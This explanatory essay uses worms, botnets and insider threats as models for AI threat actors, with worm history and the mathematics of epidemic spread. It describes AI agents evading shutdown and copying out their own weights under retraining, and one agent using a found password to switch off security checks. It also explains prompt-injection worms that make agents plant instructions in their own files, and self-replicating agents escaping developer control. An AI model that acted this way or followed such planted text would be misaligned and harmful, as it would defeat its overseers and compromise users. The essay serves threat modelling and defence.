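# Computer Worms, Botnets and Insider Threats as Models for AI Adversaries

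## What does it mean to model an AI as a worm, a botnet or an insider?

In threat modelling, computer security analysts work out in advance who could harm a system, what access and abilities they would have, and what steps they would take. Analysts have long experience of four kinds of threat: programs that spread by themselves, networks of hijacked machines, trusted people who misuse their access, and hacking groups that work for states. In the past few years, some analysts have used these four as models for a newer threat, an AI system whose own behaviour causes the harm. Modelling an AI as a worm, a botnet or an insider means claiming that it resembles the older threat closely enough for defenders to reuse what they already know. The claim can be right about some aspects of the threat, such as how it spreads, but wrong about others, such as what would make it stop.

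### The basic terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *cyber threat* as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, so a burst pipe above the server room might qualify. "Threat actor" is a narrower term for the party whose choices drive an attack, as distinct from the tools it uses. When a fraudster sends an email that pretends to be from a bank, the fraudster is the threat actor, and the email and the fake login page are tools.

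A threat model is an explicit description of who could cause a harm, what access and abilities they would have, and what steps they would take. A householder who writes down "a passing thief, through the kitchen window" and "the last tenant, who kept a key" has made a small one. Listing the two threats separately is useful because they call for different remedies, since a window lock won't keep out someone with a key.

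A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. The engineering association IEEE distinguishes it from a virus, which has to attach itself to an existing program or file to spread. An industrial standard quoted in IADC's *Worm* entry also specifies that the worm puts a complete working version of itself on each new machine. The best-known example, cited in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), is WannaCry, which in 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service.

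A botnet is a set of hijacked machines controlled by an operator. For example, the operator might use household webcams whose owners never changed the factory password to flood a website with requests all at once. The operator instructs the machines through a channel called command and control, such as a server that every webcam contacts at intervals for new instructions. A single attack can involve both a worm and a botnet, since "worm" refers to how malware spreads and "botnet" to how hijacked machines are controlled.

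An insider is someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, who may misuse that access on purpose or by mistake. A payroll clerk who sells the salary list is an insider threat, and so is a clerk who attaches the list to the wrong email. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the official US definition covers both, since it includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

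An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a well-resourced hacking group, usually state-backed, that pursues chosen targets over months or years. A typical APT might read a defence contractor's mail for a year before anyone notices. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), reproduces a NIST definition in which an APT pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it, and is determined to keep up the level of interaction that its objectives need. The definition therefore requires adaptation, which the definitions of a worm do not mention.

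An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a set task. One example is a coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In the coding assistant, it runs the tests and passes the results back to the model. Without a harness, a language model only produces text. The harness can also make up for weaknesses in the model. Guan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, a kind dismissed in earlier evaluations as too weak for serious attacks. They found that a harness that supplied the missing technical information closed the gap "to a surprising degree".

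An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. A hobbyist can run one offline on a desktop computer. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and withdraw their access, but it can do neither for a copy on somebody else's machine.

### Tool or threat actor?

A criminal who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails is using AI as a tool. He picks the victims and wants the money, and if the police arrest him the fraud stops. AI may make him faster and more convincing, but he is still the adversary, as in the old threat model.

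The AI is the threat actor when its own choices cause the harm. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a slow overnight report by morning. The agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to switch off the security checks that were slowing the work. Nobody at the company chose that, and there is no outside attacker. Pistillo and colleagues use "misalignment" for cases where a model's goals, and so its behaviour, depart from what its developer or deployer intended. They add that models also make mistakes, which can leak information just as a careless clerk's can.

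Some cases fall between tool and actor. The worm that Guan and colleagues describe is a tool in that people built it, chose the aim of spreading and released it into a test network. But the model worked out how to get into each machine, which makes the system closer to an actor. With a system like this, an analyst does better to ask separately who chose the targets, who chose the methods and who could call off the attack, because the answers may differ.

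There are few precedents for treating an AI as a threat actor, and official definitions reflect that. NIST's *threat actor* entry lists several definitions. One is "an individual or a group posing a threat", which would be hard to apply to software. Another is the source of a risk that can result in harm, which an AI agent would easily fit. Pistillo and colleagues report that most US rules on insider risk similarly refer to "a person" or define the insider as "personnel".

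The evidence is also thin. Most of the misaligned behaviour listed in their memorandum comes from research settings, and they concede that a model may behave differently once deployed than it does in a controlled adversarial test. For anomalous behaviour in the wild, they cite three press reports from 2025 and 2026. In late 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, was still aiming to produce the "first comprehensive assessments" of near-term risk from loss of control across the industry, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

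There is no settled way even to ask about an AI's motive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of METR's later work, discusses why a model would want to start a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, which is roughly what a detective would ask about a suspect. Its explanation is that training rewards models for being very aggressive about solving the problem in front of them, or about convincing people that they have solved it. This differs from the motives investigators usually consider, such as greed and grievance.

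Analysts therefore borrow comparisons from familiar security threats. In November 2024 METR published a post on rogue replication, its term for AI agents that copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown outside human control. The closest familiar threat is perhaps a botnet that has lost its operator. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the insider comparison in the title of *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*. The Apollo memorandum brought the same comparison into government policy in 2026, and Guan and colleagues presented their AI-driven worm that year.

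### How to test a borrowed threat model

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a way to examine such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She was writing about physics, but her account of why scientists use analogies applies here too. In a sentence quoted in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, she explains that an analogy can suggest extensions of a theory because people know more about the analogy than about the theory's own subject.

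Hesse divided an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy is the set of features that the two things share, the negative analogy is the set on which they differ, and the neutral analogy is the set not yet known to belong to either. The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* article illustrates the scheme with a scale model of an aeroplane. The ratio of wing length to tail length is positive because it is the same in the model and the real aircraft, while the wood is negative because the real aircraft is not made of it. Engineers build the model for its neutral features, using the known likenesses to investigate what they do not yet know. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom worked for hydrogen, but its neutral features turned out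 to be negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron.

Shared features alone do not justify an inference by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same formal rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments gather in flocks. Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the one that the analyst wants to carry over. She also required that the known differences include no essential property of the familiar thing. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid with great success, but on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

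Her second requirement can be too strict because, as Nersessian (2015) observes in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, a source model is always "false" in the sense that it never matches its target in every characteristic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which differences are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Defenders know, for example, that they can stop a traditional worm by patching, or repairing, the software flaws it enters through. Under Hesse's method, we compare this worm side by side with one driven by an AI agent to judge whether patching would stop that one too.

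| Traditional worm | AI-driven worm | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself without a person directing each step | Does the same | Positive |
| Needs a network path to the next machine and a weakness there | Needs both | Positive |
| Carries a fixed set of attacks, chosen when its author wrote it | Works out an attack for each machine it meets | Negative |
| Can infect thousands of machines within minutes | Pace on a large, defended network unknown | Neutral |

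Patching works against a traditional worm because the worm has a fixed, finite set of attacks and can't spread once defenders have repaired the flaws those attacks use. This property belongs to the negative part of the analogy because the AI agent doesn't share it. Guan and colleagues argue that closing one flaw blocks one path, and the agent can look for another. So the fact that patching stops traditional worms doesn't imply that it will stop this one, however similar they are in other ways. Each patch still removes an opening, but defenders can no longer count on any particular patch to end the outbreak.

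Although the analogy with traditional worms is a bad guide to one defence, it is a reasonable guide to network isolation. Dividing a network into isolated parts slows a traditional worm because the worm needs a path to its next victim, and the AI-driven worm needs one too. Guan and colleagues list network isolation among the defences worth pursuing.

It is still uncertain how fast such a program would move through a large organisation with defenders watching, because the experiment ran in a contained virtual network whose machines the researchers had seeded with common weaknesses, and they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

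The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when it shapes the research that should test it. A laboratory that thinks of an AI agent as an insider will tend to build tests with an employer and a secret to leak. Its findings will then be about insider behaviour, and it may never observe behaviour that has no counterpart in an office.

### The features to compare

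An analogy can hold for one feature and fail for another, so the features have to be compared one at a time. Six features matter most when the AI itself is the threat actor.

- Spread: how the threat reaches new machines, and what it needs when it arrives. For an AI agent, self-replication means setting up a working copy of both model and harness, so at least some of the machines it takes must be powerful enough to run the model.
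- Access: whether the threat breaks in from outside or starts with permissions that somebody gave it. A firewall is of little use against a payroll clerk.
- Adaptation: what happens after a defender blocks the first attempt. A traditional worm can only repeat the attacks it carries, while an APT by definition changes its approach.
- Goals: what the threat is for, and where the aim comes from. A worm has only its author's purpose. An AI agent's aim may come from the task somebody set, from habits that training rewarded, or from some mixture that its developer did not foresee.
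- Resources: what the threat consumes and who pays for it. A botnet's operator uses other people's machines and electricity. An AI agent needs computing power even to decide on its next step.
- Response to sanctions: whether the prospect of dismissal, prosecution or shutdown changes behaviour. It may restrain a clerk and it has no effect on a worm. For an AI agent this feature still belongs to the neutral part of every one of these analogies.

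## How do computer worms spread without anyone directing them?

A worm spreads by repeating a short cycle. The program picks an address on the network and checks whether a machine there has a particular flaw. If the machine has the flaw, the program uses it to get in and install a copy of itself. The copy then starts the same cycle while the original continues. Nobody has to choose a victim or approve a step, because the author made those choices before releasing the worm.

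A worm's search for new machines can be very crude. Code Red, which spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001, picked addresses at random. Of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, some 360,000 belonged to machines it could infect, so roughly one guess in 12,000 found a victim. The worm could still spread because an infected machine can try several addresses a second all day, and each machine it infects starts searching too.

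A worm's copies have to search different addresses to spread quickly. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes an early version of Code Red that started its random number generator from the same fixed value on every machine. All the copies worked through the same lists of addresses, so the worm spread at a slow, linear pace and never reached many machines. A second version, with the mistake corrected, appeared on 19 July 2001 and infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001). A person had to make the correction, because the first version could not detect that its search was failing.

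### The Morris worm

The idea of a worm is older than its use in attacks. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traces the name to the "tapeworm" programs in a 1975 science fiction novel by John Brunner. Researchers at Xerox later built worms that travelled between machines to do useful work. Spafford argues that "worm" should describe how a program propagates, because its author's intent is often hard to judge.

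On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to disrupt the internet on a large scale. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and expose the worm, so he had the worm check for an existing copy and move on if the machine reported one. But an administrator could protect a clean machine by making it falsely report a copy. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He expected any extra copies to disappear when administrators restarted their machines, which they typically did every week or two.

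The rule would have been harmless if worms had checked each machine about once a day, because the machine would have gained only one extra copy a week and a restart would have removed it. Morris badly underestimated how often the checks would happen. In Spafford's chronology, a machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If the machine had reported an existing infection every time, the rule would have added about 32 copies overnight. Each extra copy also searched for victims, which led to more checks and therefore more copies.

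Spafford, working from the program itself, describes the mechanism slightly differently. He says one worm in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others on its machine, and he too considers this the likely main cause of the overloading. At the University of Utah, the average number of processes waiting for a turn on one machine reached 100, compared with fewer than ten normally at that hour. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight.

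Morris could not stop the worm after releasing it. When he realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help. The program contained code to report to a machine at Berkeley after about one infection in fifteen, but Spafford found that an error in the code prevented it from ever sending anything.

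Morris's worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That was about a tenth of the internet at the time. University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. However, the Second Circuit reports that dealing with it cost each installation from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The prospect of punishment might have deterred him from releasing the worm, but it could not have affected how the copies behaved.

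### How fast a worm can spread

Staniford and colleagues model a worm like Code Red with the equation that epidemiologists use for a disease in a population where anyone can infect anyone else:

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *t* is time in hours. *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost none are infected.

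The equation follows from counting new infections. Of *N* vulnerable machines, *N·a* are infected and searching for others. Each would infect *K* more per hour if every vulnerable machine it found were uninfected, but only a share of 1 − *a* still are. So the number of new infections per hour is *N·a·K*·(1 − *a*), and dividing by *N* gives the equation. Growth is almost exponential at first, when 1 − *a* is close to 1, and slows as the copies increasingly find machines that are already infected.

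Under the equation, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines grows by a factor of *e* to the power *K* every hour. Staniford and colleagues found that a *K* of about 1.8 fitted the traffic from Code Red's outbreak on 19 July, which makes the factor about six. If the worm starts on one machine out of 360,000, the ratio starts at 1 to 359,999. It reaches 1 to 1, with half the machines infected, after ln(359,999) ÷ 1.8, or about 7.1 hours.

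The measured outbreak agrees well with this. Moore and Shannon put its start at around 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve passes its halfway point at 16:54 UTC, just under seven hours later.

Most of that time passes while the worm is still rare. On the same figures, it takes more than five hours to infect its first 10,000 machines, but only two more to reach 180,000. About an hour and a quarter later, it has infected 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Defenders who first notice the worm at 10,000 machines have therefore missed most of the time they had to respond.

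The model assumes that the number of vulnerable machines stays fixed, that nobody repairs any of them during the outbreak, and that every infected machine searches equally fast. Moore and Shannon still found that it fitted reasonably well. They attributed the discrepancies late in the day to machines that people had repaired or isolated, and to a cut-off time built into the worm.

*K* depends on how many addresses a machine can try per hour and on the chance that each try finds a vulnerable machine. Slammer, which spread through Microsoft database software in January 2003, was fast because each infected machine could try so many addresses. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before it could send itself. Slammer fit in a single message and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and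 colleagues, 2003) estimates an early average of 4,000 tries per second from each machine.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 75,000 infected machines. Given that number and the rate at which each infected machine scanned for others, the equation for the worm's spread predicts that the infection should double roughly every ten seconds. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, although its growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled the networks it was using.

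Mirai, which infected cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016, spread much more slowly. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues measured an initial doubling time of 75 minutes and counted 64,500 infected devices after 20 hours. They suggest several possible reasons for the slower spread, including the devices' weak processors and slow connections.

| Worm | Early doubling time | *K* per hour | Machines infected |
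|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 minutes | 1.8 | 359,000 in under 14 hours |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | about 290 | at least 75,000, most within 10 minutes |
| Mirai, August 2016 | 75 minutes | about 0.55 | 64,500 in 20 hours |

The 23-minute doubling time for Code Red follows from the *K* of 1.8. Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes instead, and Antonakakis and colleagues repeat that number. At that rate, the worm would need more than 11 hours to spread from one machine to half of 360,000, which doesn't match the timing on 19 July. The 37-minute figure would fit if the outbreak had begun on about 150 machines at once.

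Mirai is only partly a worm. Infected devices searched for new victims by themselves and reported them to a server, but a separate program run by the operator carried out the infections. The operator also seems to have prepared the launch, since a two-hour scan from a single address came before it and 834 devices were active within a minute of the botnet's appearance. A worm that started from one device and doubled every 75 minutes would have taken about 12 hours to reach that number.

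### What ends an outbreak

Some outbreaks slow down because the worm runs out of machines to infect. Code Red's growth had levelled off a few hours before midnight UTC on 19 July, and Staniford and colleagues conclude that by then it had found most of the servers it was going to find. This kind of slowdown does little to help defenders, because the worm has already infected nearly every machine it can.

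Patching ends an outbreak earlier by removing potential victims. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, *K* had fallen to about 0.7. The program was the same, so Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of its July level. A single infection would have needed about 17 hours to reach half of the machines still vulnerable, compared with seven hours in July.

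A patch only protects the machines where somebody installs it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited by July 2002, about six months before the outbreak. If a worm has several ways into a machine, defenders have to block all of them. In 1988, staff at Purdue University found that the Morris worm was reinfecting machines whose mail software they had already patched, because it had other ways in. Nimda, a worm from September 2001, probably had at least five ways in.

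New attacks have to come from people, so a botnet adapts to its surroundings only when programmers rewrite it. After Mirai's source code became public, other operators produced their own versions, and in November 2016 one of these began to exploit a flaw in home routers. The number of infected devices rose to a peak of 600,000, then declined. Antonakakis and colleagues think the best explanation for the decline is that Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the attack.

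Defenders can also stop a worm by cleaning infected machines fast enough that each one infects fewer than one other before it is cleaned. With a *K* of 1.8, they would have to clean machines within about 33 minutes of infection on average. For Slammer, the limit would have been about 12 seconds. Many sites began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider quick, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. They conclude that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

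Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password that had let it in, so the device could be infected again.

Finally, an author can program a worm to change its behavior at a set time. Code Red's copies were programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC and begin attacking the White House website. Staniford and colleagues report that the worm survived past the deadline on machines with inaccurate clocks, which allowed it to spread again in August.

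WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, tried to contact a particular unregistered web address before encrypting anything, and shut down if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher studying the worm, registered the address on the first day of the outbreak without knowing what effect this would have. New copies then shut themselves down, but files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

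### Independence and goals

Slammer spread without instructions from anyone, and its code did nothing but send out copies of itself in a loop. The resulting traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines as a side effect. Slammer had no apparent goals, which suggests that running without direction is not enough to give a program goals.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, could also operate without live instructions, but it had a precise goal. Its builders, widely reported to be the US and Israeli governments, wanted to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet, so the builders couldn't rely on sending orders once the worm was inside. They wrote a description of the target into the program instead. Stuxnet checked each machine it reached for a particular arrangement of industrial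 equipment. On almost every machine it found no match and left the equipment alone. At Natanz it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

The people who built Stuxnet were the threat actor, even though they were absent during the attack. The goal was theirs, and their program carried out decisions they had already made.

Changing circumstances can reveal the difference between a stored decision and a goal. Code Red's author programmed the worm to attack the White House website by its numerical address instead of its name. Moore and Shannon note that this, together with a check that the site was responding, made the attack "trivially easy to disable". Defenders only had to move the site to a new address. A person who wanted to take the site offline would have looked up that address, but the worm could not.

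This test can mislead, because an author can anticipate a change. Morris had thought of administrators faking an answer before he released his worm, so its one-in-seven rule only looks like a clever response to them. A response to an obstacle that nobody planned for is better evidence of a goal. Even then, the goal may have come from someone else, as it did with the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built.

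If an AI agent copied itself across a dozen machines without anyone directing it, that alone would not show that it was pursuing a goal, because the Slammer worm also spread undirected and had no goal. To find out whether the agent had one, investigators would have to look at what it did when a route was unexpectedly blocked, and then at the instructions and training that might have given it the goal.

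## Is the AI carrying the worm, writing it or acting as it?

People use "AI worm" to mean at least three different things. The AI is a carrier when AI applications follow the instructions in a hostile text and forward it to other AI applications. It is an author when a model writes a conventional worm that then runs without the model. It is an actor only when a model chooses targets and methods at each step and copies itself. Each role needs its own remedy because the text spreads in the first case, the conventional worm in the second and the model itself in the third.

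| Role of the AI | Threat actor | What spreads | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Whoever wrote the text | A piece of text | Filtering the text, or preventing applications from storing and forwarding it |
| Author | Whoever ordered the program and released it | A conventional program | Patching, isolation and the other defences against ordinary worms |
| Actor | Whoever launched the agent, or the AI itself if nobody did | The model, its harness and its instructions | Disabling every copy, or denying it machines that can run the model |

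### Carrier: a text that AI applications forward

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, so it can follow an instruction in an incoming email as though the user had written it. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a prompt injection.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a worm made from a prompt injection, named Morris-II after the 1988 original. The target was an email assistant that stores a user's mail and looks up relevant old messages whenever it drafts a new one. The worm arrives as an email, and the assistant stores it with the rest. When the user later asks for a draft on a related subject, the assistant retrieves the hostile email and the model follows the instructions in it, adding private details from other stored emails and a copy of the hostile text to the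 draft. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle starts again.

The researchers built the assistant themselves to avoid releasing a worm into a real product, and loaded it with real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In 3,000 trials, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote new emails, expanded short drafts and replied to incoming mail. When the assistant supplied 20 stored emails as context, the worm's combined success rate was about 20 per cent for replies and expanded drafts, so it would reach a new mailbox about once in every five emails.

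Most of the failures seem to have come from the lookup, since the model rarely failed to follow the worm's instructions. When Cohen and his co-authors made sure the worm reached the model, and passed the result through a chain of 20 mailboxes, the success rate stayed above 90 per cent until the eleventh mailbox.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the work presented at a computer security conference, reports that each infected client compromised 20 others within one to three days. If the earlier rate of one in five still held, 20 infections would take about 100 emails, which is a lot for one person to send in a day but plausible over three.

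In the routes the 2024 paper describes, a person still sends each email and might notice the strange text in it, although its title calls the worm "zero-click". The stolen details go to whoever receives the next email, not back to the attacker, who has no further role after launching the worm. An attacker could therefore use Morris-II to embarrass people, but would need another way to collect their data.

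The worm has to reproduce itself, which leaves a trace that a defender can look for. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares the model's input with its output and blocks suspicious overlaps. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless cases.

Later experiments tested agents with much wider powers than email assistants. OpenClaw is an open-source harness for an agent that runs on its owner's machine, where it can use files, commands and messaging services. At the start of each session, the agent reads its standing instructions from plain-text files. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that a message from one infected agent could lead another to add hostile instructions to its own instruction files. The second agent then carried out those instructions at each restart and passed them on to agents it communicated with.

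The researchers tested three routes of infection, three harmful tasks and five models, running each combination 50 times for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim stored the instructions, carried out the task after a restart and then passed the worm on. Of all trials, 63 per cent succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5. The most successful route, at 82 per cent, was through skills, which are add-on packages that agents install from a public marketplace. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 to 78 per cent.

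When agents passed the worm on in their own messages, each one reworded the text a little and the instructions became vaguer, so chains averaged three hops out of a possible five. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when the worm spread through skills, which carried the text unchanged.

As with an ordinary worm, an outbreak grows if each infected agent infects more than one other before somebody cleans it. At a success rate of 63 per cent, each agent needs to expose only two others. Zhang and colleagues assume five exposures per round of interaction, which gives about 3.2 new infections, but they did not measure that number on a live network. They expect real outbreaks to be slower, partly because people in the same channels may notice what is happening.

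Defences that relied on the model's judgement did poorly. The most specific written warnings the researchers found in public templates reduced the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent across four models. Restricting the commands an agent could run prevented the harmful tasks, but infected agents kept storing and forwarding the worm at nearly the same rate. Sandboxing reduced success to zero. It confined the agent's tools to a temporary container, so any change to the standing instructions disappeared when the session ended. None of the 82 configuration files the researchers could read on GitHub had sandboxing turned on, although only 14 came from active deployments.

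Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, got a worm to cross between harnesses. They tested three, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on repairs, and produced chains of three agents both within each harness and across them. The worm needed no human action after the first message, because these agents wake on a schedule and read their stored tasks. Zha and Wang report that the agents complied 100 per cent of the time, but they tried only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and put off publishing detailed measurements. Their result is good evidence that a worm can cross between harnesses, but it gives little indication of how often one would succeed with other models.

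Removing an agent's permissions to send messages and write files stopped the worm, but also stopped the agent's ordinary work. An agent that lost only the permission to send messages stayed infected but stopped spreading the worm, while one that lost only the permission to write files still forwarded it. Zha and Wang point out that a stored text does no harm until the agent reads it back. They instead propose software that labels any text derived from an outside source and prevents the agent from reading it back while the agent can take risky actions. In their tests, on one of the three harnesses, this blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They also prove that it prevents persistent spread, provided that the software catches every such reading and never loses a label.

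A worm that would die out within any one kind of agent can keep spreading if it crosses between kinds. Suppose each infected email assistant infects on average 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email assistants. Neither kind could sustain the worm alone, but together each infection leads to an average of 1.1 new ones. When these totals differ between kinds, the worm can keep spreading if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averages is above one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an illustrative case where this value is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside content and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381.

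In all of these experiments, the person who wrote the text is the threat actor, even though the carriers sometimes improvise. When a victim hesitated in the AgentWorm trials, the infected agent wrote its own follow-up messages, but it was still pursuing an aim the attacker had written down.

### Author: malware that a model writes

When a person has a model write a worm and then releases the worm, defenders face a conventional worm. The model may have saved its user weeks of work, but the copies have no access to it, so they can't get a new attack when the old one fails. The worm runs on what Guan and colleagues call "encoded logic", with every attack chosen before release, so patching works against it as it did against Code Red. Closing the user's account with the AI provider might prevent a second version, but it would not affect copies that are already spreading.

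Most documented cases of AI-written malware are not worms. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, and was selling it to other criminals. The buyers did not need Claude to use it.

In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described malware that queries a model while running. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It prompted an open-weight model hosted online to write the commands it needed to collect documents. Google said this was the first such malware it had seen in a live operation. A second program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's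 machine.

In programs like these, the model's role is between author and actor. It writes part of the attack after release, so a defender can't know all the code in advance. But the operators chose the victims and decided what to ask the model, and if the program spreads, it doesn't take the model with it. This gives defenders an extra option, because a provider that recognises the program's requests can refuse them. Refusing requests after release would not have stopped the ransomware that Claude helped to write.

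An attack can also start with a hostile text and switch to conventional malware partway through. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 prompt-based attacks and finds only two that ran their command and control through the model itself, one against ChatGPT and one against Microsoft Copilot. In others, including an attack on the coding agent Devin, the text only gave the attacker access. An ordinary malicious program then took over, and would have kept running even if defenders had removed every trace of the text.

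A model can be both author and actor. In 2026, for example, an Anthropic model published a malicious software package, which then ran on other people's machines without the model's involvement.

### Actor: a model that copies itself

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Palisade, treats Morris-II as a different kind of threat from a model that copies itself. In the paper's chain experiments, an agent broke into one machine after another and installed its model, its harness and the original prompt on each. Every copy could run without contacting the model's developer, so the developer could not switch it off.

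Two different situations would look much the same on an infected machine. In the first, a person deliberately launches a self-copying agent. That person is the threat actor, and might be a criminal or a member of a state group that wants to keep its access while defenders try to remove it. The agent chooses the methods, and perhaps the targets, but it spreads because it was instructed to. The Palisade experiments fit this situation, since the agent was prompted to break in and replicate.

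In the second situation, an agent copies itself on its own initiative, and the AI is the threat actor. Whether this happens depends on the agent's propensity to replicate as well as its capability, but the Palisade experiments measured only capability.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI models tend to replicate themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested attempted to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its own weights, or numerical parameters, in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. But the researchers had set up the circumstances that produced this behaviour. The UK's AI Security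 Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though its measure of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

Air and colleagues nevertheless expect the risk to grow. They argue that training could reward self-preservation without anyone intending it, because developers are training agents to work on longer tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and controls more resources. The Security Institute's results up to 2025 neither confirm this prediction nor rule it out for later models.

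Before any copying starts, defenders have different ways to intervene in the two cases. Investigators may be able to find a person who is preparing a launch, but that person can download and run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. A frontier model acting on its own would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems or recreate them elsewhere, then find hardware powerful enough to run them. The developer can guard the weights and watch for the attempt. Once either kind of agent has spread, defenders have to disable every copy, and arresting whoever launched the first one will not stop the rest.

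### Agents that rent their model

An agent could also copy itself without copying its model. Each OpenClaw agent differs from the others mainly in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that hold its instructions, personality and memory. Anyone can download the rest of the harness, and the model often runs on a provider's servers. An agent could therefore rent a server, upload its files, install the harness and start a second agent that sends its requests to the same provider. Some writers on AI safety call such an agent a "personality self-replicator".

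A personality self-replicator would be very easy to copy. The larger model in the Palisade experiments took up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much as the self-replicator's text files, and needed a machine with powerful graphics processors. The self-replicator could run on a cheap server, because the model provider does the heavy computing.

In return, it would depend on the provider and on whoever pays for the account. If several copies share an account, closing it stops all of them. The provider would first have to recognise them, which could be difficult when legitimate agents make similar requests. Copies with money or stolen credentials could open new accounts. They could also move to an open-weight model on a machine they control. They would then be replicating in the full sense, and the provider could no longer stop them.

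A personality self-replicator could change as it spread, because each agent can edit its files before starting the next. Changes that helped copies survive or multiply would tend to become more common, even if no agent understood why they worked. By contrast, programmers had to write Mirai's variants. How far a self-replicator would adapt in this way is uncertain, since many edits would make an agent worse at surviving.

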